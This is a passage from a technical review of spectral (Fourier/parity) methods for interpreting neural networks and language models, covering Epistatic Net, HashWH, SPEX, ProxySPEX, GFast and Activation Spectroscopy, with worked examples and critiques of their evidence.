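In the *Peer Review File* (2021), one of the journal's two reviewers found the improvements in accuracy "only minimal". The same reviewer called the GB1 analysis "inherently flawed" because most combinations of its 80 binary inputs are biologically impossible. Aghazadeh and colleagues replied that an ordinary network also has interactions between incompatible inputs, and that their method merely pushes these towards zero. They also added measurements of how well the networks recovered the true coefficients, and both reviewers were then satisfied. The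 criticism about accuracy seems fair for GB1 and avGFP, but less so for Entacmaea, where needing only a third of the data would matter to a laboratory.

Gorji and colleagues tested HashWH on the same three proteins and on the graphics-processor program. They compared it with ordinary networks, EN-S, two kinds of tree ensemble and Lasso, a linear regression that penalises the absolute values of its coefficients. HashWH did best on nearly all datasets and training sizes, although its lead was smaller than on the artificial targets.

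For the Entacmaea protein, the researchers used 40 to 200 training examples but about 4,000 validation examples to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. All the neural networks and tree ensembles had these extra labels, so the comparison is still informative, but the accuracies would probably be lower in a laboratory that had only 200 measurements in total. They also left out Epistatic Net's exact penalty, which is feasible for 13 inputs and would have shown how much accuracy the approximation loses.

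### Are high-degree terms responsible for the gains?

Gorji and colleagues motivate HashWH partly by the importance of high-degree terms. They write that the energy at degrees three and four in the Entacmaea protein is comparable to that at degree one, but their figure for the 100 largest coefficients seems to show otherwise.

| Degree | Share of the energy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2% |
| 2 | 76.2% |
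| 3 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.5% |

Degree three has less than half the energy of degree one, and degree four has about a fifth. Degrees one and two together hold 90%, which fits the R² of 0.87 that Poelwijk and colleagues found when they kept only terms up to degree two. That leaves little energy at higher degrees, so high-degree terms alone are unlikely to explain a gain in R² of more than 0.1 from fewer than 100 examples. The penalty seems more likely to help mainly by removing false coefficients and improving the estimates at degrees one and two.

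Gorji and colleagues also cite their deletion experiment, in which keeping the largest coefficients of a random forest gave better predictions than keeping those of lowest degree. This result is almost inevitable for Entacmaea because the test variants are a random sample of the whole cube. By Parseval's identity, the best terms to keep are then those with the largest coefficients, provided that the forest's coefficients are accurate. The processor data are more informative because they don't cover the cube evenly.

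The forests also trained on 5,000 protein variants and 100,000 processor settings, enough data to make the large coefficients easy to identify. With 100 examples, many coefficients look large only by chance, so a preference for low degrees could still be a sensible guess.

### A theory of when the penalty helps

Aghazadeh, Rajaraman and colleagues studied the exact penalty theoretically in *Spectral Regularization Allows Data-frugal Learning over Combinatorial Spaces*. They assume that the target has k non-zero coefficients and that some setting of the network's weights computes it exactly. Given N noisy examples, they prove that under certain conditions training finds weights whose distance from the correct ones is at most of order

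√(kn/N).

The number of examples needed depends on the total number of coefficients, 2^n, only through its logarithm, which is proportional to n. Choosing k frequencies out of 2^n takes roughly kn bits, so one can't expect to need many fewer examples. The paper also proves a matching lower bound for one class of functions.

The main condition is on the squared difference between the network's outputs and the true values on the training strings. The stronger version, called the restricted secant inequality, requires the gradient of this squared difference to point away from the correct weights, so that gradient descent on it would move towards them. The weaker version, called quadratic growth, requires only that the squared difference grow at least in proportion to the squared distance from the correct weights, but the network must then also fit the training examples closely.

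Neither version can hold for all weights of an ordinary network, because swapping two neurons in the same layer changes the weights but not the function. Aghazadeh, Rajaraman and colleagues deal with this by measuring the distance to the nearest equivalent arrangement of the neurons.

A harder problem arises when a network has more weights than training examples. There are then always directions in which a small change to the weights leaves the outputs on all training strings unchanged to first order. Along these directions the squared difference grows more slowly than quadratically, so the condition fails.

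The researchers tested for quadratic growth by randomly perturbing the weights of small networks and measuring the effect on 1,000 examples. One network had 1,551 weights, more than the number of examples, so there must have been directions in which small weight changes had almost no effect on its outputs for those examples. Random perturbations almost never point in those directions, so the positive results are weak evidence that the condition holds.

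The theorem also requires a minimum number of examples that grows like n³ + nk. For 13 inputs, n³ alone is about 2,200, before any constants, but the experiments on real data used only 30 labelled sequences for training and validation combined. The theory shows that a spectral penalty can work well in principle, but it does not explain these experiments.

On artificial targets with 13 inputs, the penalty reduced the number of examples needed to learn single parities, sums of ten pairwise terms and staircases. With 30 sequences from the Entacmaea protein or from one of two DNA-repair datasets, it lowered both the average prediction error and its variation between runs. The regularised network also did better than Lasso applied directly to the coefficients, which somewhat supports the claim that networks can use structure beyond sparsity.

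### Cheaper penalties and other approaches

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* proposes a regulariser that rewards a model for giving similar outputs after small random changes to its inputs. It needs only one extra run of the model per training step. In tests on modular addition and on parities with some wrong labels, it made transformers generalise sooner.

However, noise stability favours low degrees rather than sparsity. If each binary input flips with a probability of 5%, a parity of degree d keeps a correlation of 0.9^d with its original value. A sum of 100 single-input terms therefore has a stability of 0.9, compared with 0.59 for a single parity of five inputs. The penalty could help a network that has learned false high-degree terms, but it would not remove the false low-degree terms that Gorji and colleagues found.

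*Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026) avoids the need for a penalty by selecting coefficients from a fixed set of parities.

### Is the regularised network easier to read?

Most of these experiments measure how well a network predicts new data. Better predictions usually mean a more accurate spectrum, but they don't show whether the spectrum has few enough terms to be useful or whether its individual terms are right. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) proposes a separate R² for the coefficients of each degree, which can reveal errors at high degrees even when the overall score is good. For a single set of four sites, this score is undefined at degree four because there is only one coefficient, so there is no variation to explain. The error measure of Gorji and colleagues avoids this problem by dividing by the target's energy.

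Aghazadeh and colleagues compared coefficients directly in two cases. For a set of *E. coli* measurements, the spectrum of the regularised network matched the measured one with an R² of 0.67, against 0.41 for the ordinary network. For Entacmaea, the penalty reduced the normalised error in the coefficients by more than 0.07 at every training size.

They also checked whether large interactions identify parts of the protein that touch. For a network trained on 60 variants, the penalty raised the F1 score, which counts both false alarms and misses, from 0.67 to 0.76 for pairs of sites, but only from 0.66 to 0.68 for groups of three. The researchers acknowledge in the *Peer Review File* that contact is an imperfect test, since distant sites can also interact.

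A term may be missing from a regularised spectrum only because it was too small for the chosen λ. When a reviewer asked why the three largest *E. coli* terms were all single mutations, Aghazadeh and colleagues replied that a weaker penalty would have let in more interactions, including false ones. Readers of such a spectrum should therefore repeat the training with several values of λ to see which terms remain.

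There is little direct evidence about the spectrum of larger networks. The layer sizes that Gorji and colleagues report imply that their largest network had about 770,000 weights and biases, which is tiny by current standards. They don't report how many coefficients it takes to describe their larger networks with and without HashWH. Neither group tested whether people understand a regularised network better, or whether a sparse transform needs fewer queries to recover its spectrum.

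A test that Aghazadeh and colleagues ran on an ordinary avGFP network could help show whether the penalty makes a network easier to read. They recovered the network's spectrum twice, each time from a different sample of about five million strings. The single-input coefficients agreed closely, with an R² of 0.99, but only 10% of the pairwise interactions were exactly the same. If the penalty helps, repeating the test on a regularised network should produce two lists of interactions that agree much better.

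## What has been read from language models by masking their inputs?

Each position in a language model's prompt holds one of tens of thousands of tokens rather than a binary value, and a spectrum over all possible prompts would be useless even if someone could compute it. Researchers therefore fix one prompt and vary which parts of it they mask. Masking a part means replacing it with a placeholder, such as the symbol for an unknown word. A prompt with n parts has 2^n masked versions, and scoring the model's output on each one gives a function on the Boolean cube.

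The parts can be words, sentences, documents or patches of an image. For a classifier, the score is usually a logit. For a model that writes text, *SPEX* first records the model's answer to the unmasked prompt. The score measures how probable that answer is under the model when parts of the prompt are masked.

The resulting spectrum describes the model only around this one prompt. Changing a word of the prompt gives a new function with its own 2^n values. Masking methods need thousands of new model runs for each prompt, whereas FourierShap approximates a network once and reuses the result.

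### Two words and four maskings

This example masks only "never" and "dull" in the sentence "The film is never dull". The scores in the table are invented logits for a positive review.

| "never" | "dull" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 3 |
| kept | masked | −1 |
| masked | kept | −3 |
| masked | masked | 1 |

SPEX codes a kept word as the bit 1, which corresponds to −1 in our notation, so a masked word is +1. The parity of the pair is +1 in the first and last rows and −1 in the other two. The pair coefficient is therefore

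(3 + 1 + 3 + 1)/4 = 2.

The coefficient of "never" is −1, and the coefficient of "dull" and the mean are both 0, so the function is −x₁ + 2x₁x₂, where x₁ stands for "never" and x₂ for "dull". A negative coefficient for a single word means that keeping the word raises the score on average. Keeping "dull" lowers the score by 4 when "never" is masked and raises it by 4 when "never" is kept, so its average effect is zero.

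The pair accounts for 80% of the variance, so an explanation that adds up one number per word can reach an R² of at most 0.2. The Shapley values are 2 for "never" and 0 for "dull", which would suggest that "never" counts as praise and "dull" has no effect. *SPEX* gives a similar example with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give both "never" and "fails" a positive score, while SPEX finds the double negative.

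### How SPEX chooses its masks

Like SPRIGHT, SPEX uses bucket sums and shifted copies, but *SPEX* reports that the original SPRIGHT algorithm fails on every problem in the paper. The most important change SPEX makes to SPRIGHT is in the shifts.

SPEX uses three random groupings of 256 buckets each. For a prompt of 1,000 words, it runs the model on one unshifted and 55 shifted copies of each grouping, for a total of 3 · 256 · 56 = 43,008 runs. The simplest version of the method, which uses one shift per word, would need about 770,000. All masks are known in advance, so the runs can be done in parallel. A fast transform of each copy then gives the bucket sums.

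The 55 shifts come from an error-correcting code, which adds check bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors. Here the message is the frequency, written as 1,000 zeros and ones. Each shift flips a chosen set of words, and the sign of a lone coefficient changes if its frequency contains an odd number of those words. This gives one check bit per shift. SPEX measures the check bits but not the message, so it initially sets every bit of the message to zero. If the frequency has degree three, only three of the 1,000 bits are wrong, and the decoder can correct them as it would any other errors.

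For example, suppose a code for four inputs uses three shifts. The first flips inputs 1, 2 and 4, the second flips 1, 3 and 4, and the third flips 2, 3 and 4. A lone coefficient at {1} changes sign in the first two copies, one at {2} in the first and third, one at {3} in the last two, and one at {4} in all three. Three shifts therefore identify any single input among four. If the sign changes in only one copy, the decoder treats the change as an error and returns the empty set as the frequency. This code does not work for pairs, because a coefficient at {1,2} changes sign in the last two copies, exactly like one at {3}.

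SPEX uses a BCH code that corrects up to five errors. Decoding always succeeds if the degree of the frequency plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. SPEX also tries a few alternatives with the least certain signs reversed, which can let it decode noisier buckets.

Two checks then filter out false results. First, the decoded frequency must belong to the bucket it came from, and a wrong frequency would pass this check only about once in 256 times. Second, its predicted signs must closely match those of the bucket's values. SPEX estimates the coefficient by undoing the predicted signs and averaging the values. It then subtracts the term and decodes again, repeating until it finds nothing new.

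### Faithfulness on random masks

*SPEX* reports tests on three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT, a small language model, classifies 160 film reviews, and the inputs are the words. In the other two, a Llama model with three billion parameters answers 100 questions from each of two datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic on a passage, and the inputs are words. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, and the inputs are sentences.

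The paper measures faithfulness as the R² of the explanation on 10,000 new random masks. The table shows averages with 256 buckets per grouping. The column for single scores gives the better result from LIME, which fits a sparse linear model, or Banzhaf values. The last column gives the best result from fitting all interactions up to a fixed degree, where this was feasible.

| Task and length | Coefficients found | SPEX | Single scores | All interactions up to a degree |
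|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 (degree 4) |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 (degree 2) |
| Reviews, 512–1,013 words | 86 | 0.73 | 0.61 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 (degree 2) |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 (degree 4) |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 96 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 (degree 3) |
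| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

Parseval's identity implies that no sum of single scores can have an R² above the share of variance at degree one. The gap between SPEX and the single-score methods therefore comes mostly from the models, whose outputs depend on interactions. The gap is largest for short HotpotQA prompts, where single sentences explain only 38% of the variance. SHAP did much worse than the other single-score methods, with an R² below zero on most long inputs, but Shapley values are designed to divide up the score of the intact prompt, not to predict the scores of masked prompts.

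Trying every interaction up to some degree works about as well as SPEX where it is feasible, and better on HotpotQA with 16–31 sentences. SPEX's advantage is that it still runs with 1,000 inputs, which form half a million pairs and 166 million triples.

### Are these spectra sparse and of low degree?

*SPEX* reports that only about 10^−100 percent of the coefficients in its explanations are non-zero. This figure is not very informative, because any list short enough to store would contain a tiny fraction of 2^1,000 coefficients. SPEX keeps on average 37% of all possible coefficients for the shortest reviews, where it reproduces the model almost perfectly.

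The results for long prompts also partly reflect the algorithm's limits. With three groupings of 256 buckets, SPEX can't return more than a few hundred terms, and its decoder can't return any of degree six or more. As reviews grow from about ten words to about 1,000, the number of terms it returns falls from 370 to 86, but R² also falls from 1.00 to 0.73. The unexplained 27% of the variance could come from thousands of small coefficients or from interactions of high degree.

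The R² values still limit how much of the variance can lie at high degrees. In reviews of 16–31 words, SPEX reaches an R² of 0.97 with about 209 coefficients, so at most about 3% of the variance lies above degree five. For the shortest HotpotQA prompts, fits limited to degrees one, two, three and four reach 0.38, 0.63, 0.77 and 0.84, which leaves at most 16% above degree four. The evidence for low degree is therefore good for short prompts, but the question is open for DROP passages of about 1,000 words, where SPEX misses 45% of the variance.

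### Replacing the decoder with boosted trees

Tens of thousands of runs per prompt are too many for a large model. In ProxySPEX, Butler and colleagues reduce the number by using a pattern they call hierarchy, in which a set of inputs with a large coefficient tends to have subsets with large coefficients too.

They measure hierarchy on the list of frequencies with the k largest coefficients. For each frequency, they remove one input at a time and compute the fraction of the resulting smaller sets that are also in the list. They then average these scores. In the list ∅, {1}, {2}, {1,3}, the first three frequencies score 1. The last scores 1/2 because {1} is in the list but {3} is not, so the average is 7/8. On 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, with explanations that had an R² above 0.9, the average was always above 80%.

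This number alone would be weak evidence, because any frequency made of one input scores 1 as long as the empty set is in the list. A list with the empty set, 50 single inputs and ten pairs of other inputs would score 84% without any hierarchy among the pairs. But Butler and colleagues also counted the frequencies that can be built from the empty set by adding one input at a time, with every intermediate set in the list. The ten pairs would fail this test, while nearly 100% of the frequencies in the real lists passed.

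These chains are the same as in staircase functions, and decision trees learn such functions easily. The learning algorithm builds a tree greedily, one split at a time, choosing the input that most reduces the error. For x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the best first split is on x₁. Once x₁ is fixed, x₂ has an effect of its own, and once x₂ is also fixed, x₃ does too. For the parity x₁x₂x₃ alone, no first split reduces the error.

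ProxySPEX draws masks uniformly at random, runs the language model on the masked inputs, and fits gradient-boosted trees to the scores, training each tree on the errors left by the earlier ones. It then extracts the trees' exact coefficients without running the model again and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients match the faithfulness of the full list for reviews of 256–512 words and for captioned images with 60–85 parts. A final regression on the same masks can improve the kept coefficients.

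ProxySPEX was tested with up to 8n log₂ n masks for n inputs, or about 5,300 for 100 inputs, compared with 31,488 for SPEX with 256 buckets. Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for the same faithfulness. Fitting the trees also takes time, so the total time falls by less, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, a larger model that matches images to captions. With few masks, SPEX is often no better than a linear fit, while ProxySPEX is better and keeps improving after the linear fit levels off.

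The reduction in model calls depends on the hierarchy. When the researchers built a function from ten random parities of five inputs each, with no smaller terms, the boosted trees fitted it poorly. If a language model had such an interaction, ProxySPEX would have no smaller terms to guide its search. A low R² could reveal the problem only if the interaction held a noticeable share of the energy.

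### Attention heads as inputs

The same method works on anything that researchers can switch on and off. Butler and colleagues applied it to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. They studied three layers at a time, so n = 96, and removed heads by setting their outputs to zero. The score was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. They tested 5,000 random subsets of heads for each group of layers, which took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

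They used the fitted coefficients to choose which heads to keep and tested the smaller model on the remaining 111 questions. ProxySPEX kept more accuracy than a linear fit or the best of 5,000 random subsets at all three sizes they tried. Each question changes accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, so small differences mean little. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, had much more energy in the last layers than in the first.

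However, finding important heads may not require interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that gives each head a single score. The method used 300 runs to search all 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B for the five that matter most for school mathematics. Removing those five lowered accuracy about as much as removing the five chosen by ProxySPEX, which had 500 runs and only 96 heads to search. Limited computing power meant that ProxySPEX had a tenth of its original number of runs, so the comparison doesn't show that interactions are useless for pruning. It suggests trying the single-score method first when the aim is only to find a handful of heads, because that method needs fewer runs.

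### Training images as inputs

A second experiment used one input for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Each input records whether its image was used for training, and the score is how strongly the trained network prefers the right class for one test image. Computing the score for each choice of training images requires training a network, so Butler and colleagues used 300,000 networks that other researchers had already trained, each on a random half of the images.

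They looked for groups of training images whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For a test image of a horse, they found a group of redundant dog pictures with similar silhouettes, and for a car, a sports car, a yellow truck and a red delivery vehicle that helped the network more together than the sum of their separate effects.

The pictures are weaker evidence than the other experiments, though they look plausible. Butler and colleagues converted the coefficients to the AND (Möbius) basis before ranking the groups. A Möbius coefficient describes the effect of adding images to an otherwise empty training set, but every network in the experiment had about 25,000 training images, so the values depend on the boosted trees extrapolating far from the data. The paper calls its definition of helpful groups a heuristic and mentions that it picked out redundant bird images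 for a test image of a frog. Parity coefficients average over random halves of the data, so they would stay closer to what was measured.

### Correcting the trees

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, criticise ProxySPEX for returning the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the language model. Their method, ProxySHAP, also starts with boosted trees, but then uses the same masks to estimate the interactions of the residual, the difference between the model and the trees. It adds these to the trees' interactions, which works because interaction scores are linear in the function. They also compute the trees' scores without first extracting parity coefficients, a step whose computation can grow like 4^d with the depth d of a tree.

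The correction can make estimates worse. For Shapley interactions of k ≥ 2 inputs, the bound on its variance grows like n^(k−1) divided by the number of masks, where n is the number of inputs. With 300 words as inputs, n^(k−1) is 300 for pairs and 90,000 for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of masks is much larger than n^(k−1). They report lower errors than ProxySPEX on 54 datasets.

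Parity coefficients suffer less from this problem. Let g be the function that the trees compute. Then

f̂(S) = ĝ(S) + average of (f(x) − g(x))χ_S(x).

If the residual has variance 0.2, an average over 10,000 new random masks has a typical error of about 0.0045 at every degree. The Banzhaf interaction index multiplies the coefficient by (−2)^|S|, so the error grows to about 0.14 for a set of five inputs. A researcher checking a few terms from ProxySPEX could therefore correct them in the parity basis before converting them to another score.

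### What the placeholder does

The spectrum depends on how we remove words as well as on the model. Suppose we delete masked words from "The film is never dull" instead of replacing them, and the four scores, in the same order as before, become 3, 1, −3 and −1. The model and its score for the intact sentence are unchanged, but the function is now −2x₁ + x₁x₂, and the pair's share of the variance drops from 80% to 20%.

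Text can be masked by replacing it with a placeholder or by deleting it, and neither method is the correct one. A placeholder marks where text is missing, while deletion can leave a different sentence that makes sense on its own. For images, *SPEX* blurs the masked patches, which leaves some colour and shape behind. Repeating an analysis with a second placeholder would show which interactions depend on the choice of placeholder.

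Masked prompts are also unusual inputs, because a uniformly random mask removes about half of the words. Some of the interactions may reflect how the model handles missing words. For instance, if a model's predictions became less certain whenever more than a third of the words were missing, its score would depend non-linearly on the number of masked words. This would create interactions between unrelated words.

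### Does the explanation hold for the intact prompt?

Measuring faithfulness on random masks doesn't answer this question. With 100 words, a random mask has about a 1.5 × 10^−17 chance of keeping 90 or more, so the training and test masks are all far from the intact prompt. A model might, for example, recall a famous puzzle only when all 20 words of the opening sentence are present. Like a hidden trigger, this recall would barely affect R², but it would determine the answer the user sees.

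One check, which takes a single run, is to add up the listed terms for the intact prompt and compare the sum with the model's score. In a removal test, researchers use the explanation to predict which r inputs would change the score most if masked, then mask only those. When r is small, nearly the whole prompt stays unmasked. In *SPEX*, the method of the same name chose better inputs than any other method tested on DROP and HotpotQA prompts with 32–63 parts. Butler and colleagues report that masking the inputs chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than masking those chosen by a linear fit.

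Another test compares the interactions with human judgement. People have marked the sentences needed to answer each HotpotQA question. *SPEX* takes the ten largest interactions and averages the fraction of their sentences that people marked. SPEX scored higher than two methods that try all interactions up to degree three. In one prompt of 128 sentences, its largest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences, out of 341,376 possible triples. But the average score doesn't test whether the model combines the right sentences, because three separate terms for the marked sentences get the same full score as one joint term. It also assumes that the model uses the same sentences a person would.

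Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, raise the related objection that the annotations are a flat set of items, while SPEX returns combinations. They grade interpretation methods on five levels of evidence and give SPEX partial credit on three. It gets no credit for showing that different users understand its results in the same way, or for producing predictions that later experiments confirm. They also note that it has been tested on only a few datasets. Yu helped develop SPEX, which makes the criticism somewhat more credible.

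The closest thing to such an experiment used a trick version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was answering the original problem.

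Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, tested both explanations by rewording the prompt instead of inserting placeholders. Replacing "trolley" with synonyms such as "tram" had little effect, but replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. This supports the four-way interaction on prompts that a person might write, which an R² measured on masked prompts cannot do. However, the test used only one prompt, and the article gives no result for replacing four other words, or for replacing only "pulling" and "lever".

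A similar test in *SPEX* had a weaker result. A small Llama model answered the same puzzle correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 runs. SPEX gave many words in the sentence about physical strain a negative effect, even though that sentence contains a reason to leave the lever alone. Deleting the sentence raised the accuracy, as predicted, but only to 20.8%.

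## What if most binary inputs never occur?

Each coefficient is an average over all 2^n input strings, but real data may contain only a tiny fraction of them. The dataset for the protein GB1 is an extreme case. It varies four sites, each of which can hold any of 20 amino acids, giving 20⁴ = 160,000 variants. The usual one-hot encoding gives each amino acid at each site its own bit, which is 1 if that amino acid is present and 0 otherwise, so the four sites take 80 bits. Only about one in 8 × 10¹⁸ of the 2^80 possible strings represents a variant. A typical random string would put about ten amino acids at each site.

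If a network's outputs lie between −1 and 1, the 160,000 valid strings together contribute at most about 10^−19 to any coefficient. The rest comes from inputs that could never occur in training or use. Two networks can therefore agree on every GB1 variant and still have completely different spectra. A reviewer called the GB1 analysis in the Epistatic Net paper flawed, and the criticism is fair, at least for reading the coefficients. The Entacmaea data don't have this problem, because all 8,192 combinations of the 13 mutations are real proteins.

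### Fictitious interactions

One-hot encoding also makes it unclear what counts as an interaction. For example, a single site with three possible amino acids is coded by three bits. In our notation a 1 becomes −1, so the valid strings are (−1, +1, +1), (+1, −1, +1) and (+1, +1, −1). The product x₁x₂x₃ is −1 for all three, so x₁x₂ = −x₃. A network that computes x₃ therefore gives the same output for every amino acid as one that computes −x₁x₂. But the first has a single coefficient at {3}, while the second has a single coefficient at {1,2}, which looks like an interaction.

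Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) call such terms "fictitious interactions" in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*. For GB1, they can have very high degrees. On valid strings, the parity of any set of bits at a site is minus the parity of the site's other bits, so a single bit equals, up to sign, a parity of 79 bits.

A more compact code would reduce the number of invalid strings. Five bits can encode 20 amino acids, so 20 bits could describe all four sites, and 15% of the strings would be valid. But each bit would stand for an arbitrary group of amino acids, so its coefficient would be hard to interpret.

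### Inputs with more than two values

We can avoid one-hot encoding altogether by using a transform that allows more than two values per input. For an input with q values, numbered m = 0, 1, …, q − 1, the functions 1 and x_i give way to the q functions

ω^(km) for k = 0, 1, …, q − 1, where ω = e^(2πi/q) and i is here the imaginary unit.

The powers of ω are q equally spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane. For q = 2, ω is −1, and the two functions are the constant 1 and the sign (−1)^m, as before. A frequency now assigns a number k to every input, and its function is the product of the corresponding powers. GB1 then has 160,000 frequencies for its 160,000 variants, so every string in the average is a real protein.

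These coefficients are harder to read than parity coefficients because they are complex numbers and, for larger q, depend on how we number the amino acids. However, the total energy of all frequencies that involve exactly the same sites does not depend on the numbering, so it is still a meaningful measure of how those sites interact. A simple function can also have many nonzero coefficients. For example, a function that only checks for a particular amino acid at one site has 20 coefficients of size 1/20, compared with two in the one-hot encoding.

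*Efficient Algorithm for Sparse Fourier Transform of Generalized q-ary Functions* (Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh, 2025) presents GFast, a fast method for such functions. It computes bucket sums and peels them, much as SPRIGHT does. If a coefficient is alone in its bucket, moving input i to its next value multiplies it by ω^k, where k is the coefficient's frequency at that input. The angle of rotation gives k, which has q possible values.

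Earlier methods required every input to have the same number of possible values. A network that predicts heart disease from 12 categorical features, each with up to five values, has about 4.5 million valid input combinations. Padding every feature to five values gives 244 million combinations, nearly all of them meaningless. GFast lets each input have its own number of values. On artificial functions with 20 inputs and 1,000 coefficients, it used up to 16 times fewer samples than the padded method and ran up to eight times faster.

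For the heart disease network, GFast used 13 times fewer samples than the padded method, but its list of coefficients missed 37% of the energy, against 42% for the padded method. This example also doesn't need a sparse transform, because at a million runs a second, one could run the network on all 4.5 million combinations in under five seconds and compute the exact spectrum. A network that predicts fluorescence from 12 protein sites is a better test, since it has 86 billion combinations even after Tsui and colleagues kept only the most predictive amino acids at each site. GFast missed 42% of the energy there with a budget of a million samples, and the padded method missed 54%. Tsui and colleagues expect performance to degrade when each input can take thousands of values, as in language.

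GFast removes strings that are impossible because of the encoding, but it still gives every remaining combination the same weight. In a mushroom dataset that Ferrere and colleagues use, 22 categorical features allow about 10¹⁴ combinations, and the data contain 8,124. Most of the others probably don't occur in real mushrooms.

### Setting the function to zero outside the data

Reing and colleagues face the same problem inside networks. Their method, Activation Spectroscopy (ActSpec), treats each neuron in a chosen layer as on or off and studies how the output depends on the pattern. Many patterns may never occur when the network processes real data. ActSpec therefore replaces the function f with a function g that equals f on the patterns in the data and 0 on all others. If the data contain N different patterns, then

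ĝ(S) = (N / 2^n) · (average of f(x)χ_S(x) over the N patterns).

Apart from the factor N/2^n, each coefficient is now the average product of the output and a parity within the data.

Of all the functions that agree with f on the data, g has the least energy (average squared value) because it is 0 on every other input. But its spectrum is rarely the sparsest. The earlier network that memorised 200 answers and output 0 elsewhere was a function of this kind.

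Reing and colleagues give an example with five variables and four patterns. The table shows only the signs of the values and adds a column for the product x₁x₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| + | − | − | − | − | + | − |
| − | + | − | − | − | + | − |
| − | − | + | + | + | + | + |

The output equals x₃ in every row. It also equals x₄ and x₁x₂, and x₅ never changes. The product of f and x₃ is 1 in all four rows, so the coefficient at {3} is 4/32 = 1/8. The same is true of any parity that matches f on these rows, and there are eight of them:

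{3}, {4}, {1,2}, {3,5}, {4,5}, {1,2,5}, {1,2,3,4} and {1,2,3,4,5}.

All other coefficients are zero. A reader of this spectrum might conclude that the output depends on a joint effect of all five variables, even though x₃ alone predicts it.

### The redundancy filter

To remove such duplicates, ActSpec adds a step to the Goldreich-Levin search. Before the search adds a variable to a set, it checks whether the variable correlates, within the data, with the parity of any subset of the variables already there. If so, it leaves the variable out. In the example, x₅ equals the constant 1, which is the parity of the empty set, so no set can contain it. Once a set contains 1 and 2, it can't gain 3 or 4, because both equal x₁x₂. (The paper instead gives x₃ = x₁x₂x₄x₅ as the redundancy, but that product is 1 in all four rows.)

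The filter estimates the sum of the squared correlations for all 2^r subsets of a set of r variables at once, the same way the search estimates the energy of a group. It accepts the variable only if the sum is small.

This rule keeps {3}, {4} and {1,2}. The filter removes redundancy within a set but not between sets, so it keeps the pair {1,2} although a single variable would be enough. Reing and colleagues record the redundant variables, which helps a reader see that several descriptions fit equally well.

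We can't tell from the data which of these descriptions matches the network's computation. A network that uses only x₃ and one that multiplies x₁ by x₂ produce the same four rows. Running both on a fifth pattern, with only x₃ flipped, would distinguish them, but ActSpec defines its function as 0 on that pattern. Its coefficients describe the network's behavior on the data and omit some of what query access could reveal.

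### Tests with a known answer

The first test uses a function of four inputs. The function is +1 if x₃ = x₄ = 1, if the inputs never increase from first to last, or if they never decrease, and it is −1 otherwise. Its coefficients have three distinct absolute values.

| Size of coefficient | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| 5/8 | {3,4} |
| 3/8 | {1,2}, {1,4}, {2,3} |
| 1/8 | the other twelve |

Summing the squares gives influences of 3/8 for inputs 1 and 2, and 5/8 for inputs 3 and 4. Reing and colleagues compared these values with the input importance scores from ActSpec and eight attribution methods. They measured the differences by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of shares.

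| Test | ActSpec | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| network with hand-set weights | 0 | 0.0794 |
| trained network | 0 | 0.0312 |
| one constant input added | 0 | 0.1656 |
| 96 noise inputs added, 1,000 samples | 0.0424 | 0.2460 |
| 96 noise inputs added, 50 samples | 0.1875 | 0.2498 |

With just 50 samples per estimate, ActSpec reliably found only the largest coefficients, such as the one at {3,4}. The paper attributes the zeros in the first rows to finding the four largest coefficients. Those four alone would give a distance of about 0.03, because the other twelve coefficients also add to the influences. The distance is zero only if one spreads the missing energy evenly over the other frequencies, which happens to be right for this function.

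The comparison favours ActSpec because it treats influence as the correct answer, which one can calculate directly from the coefficients, while the other methods estimate different quantities. In the test with a constant input, the other methods often rated that input as the most important. Reing and colleagues count this as an error because a constant input carries no information about the output. But the network might still give different answers if someone changed that input. Whether that makes the input important depends on whether we want to explain the network or its behaviour on the data.

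The noise inputs test whether the search can find a few relevant variables among 100, but they don't test the treatment of missing patterns, because random noise can take any value.

### Digits and sentences

The next tests use MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 pixels. For a network that distinguished 0 from 8, ActSpec selected pixels in the bar across the middle of the 8. For 1 and 7, it selected the top bar of the 7 and pixels related to its width and angle. For all ten digits, it selected pixels around each digit's outline. Two attribution methods selected roughly the same pixels regardless of the task. These results look sensible, but the evidence for them is only visual.

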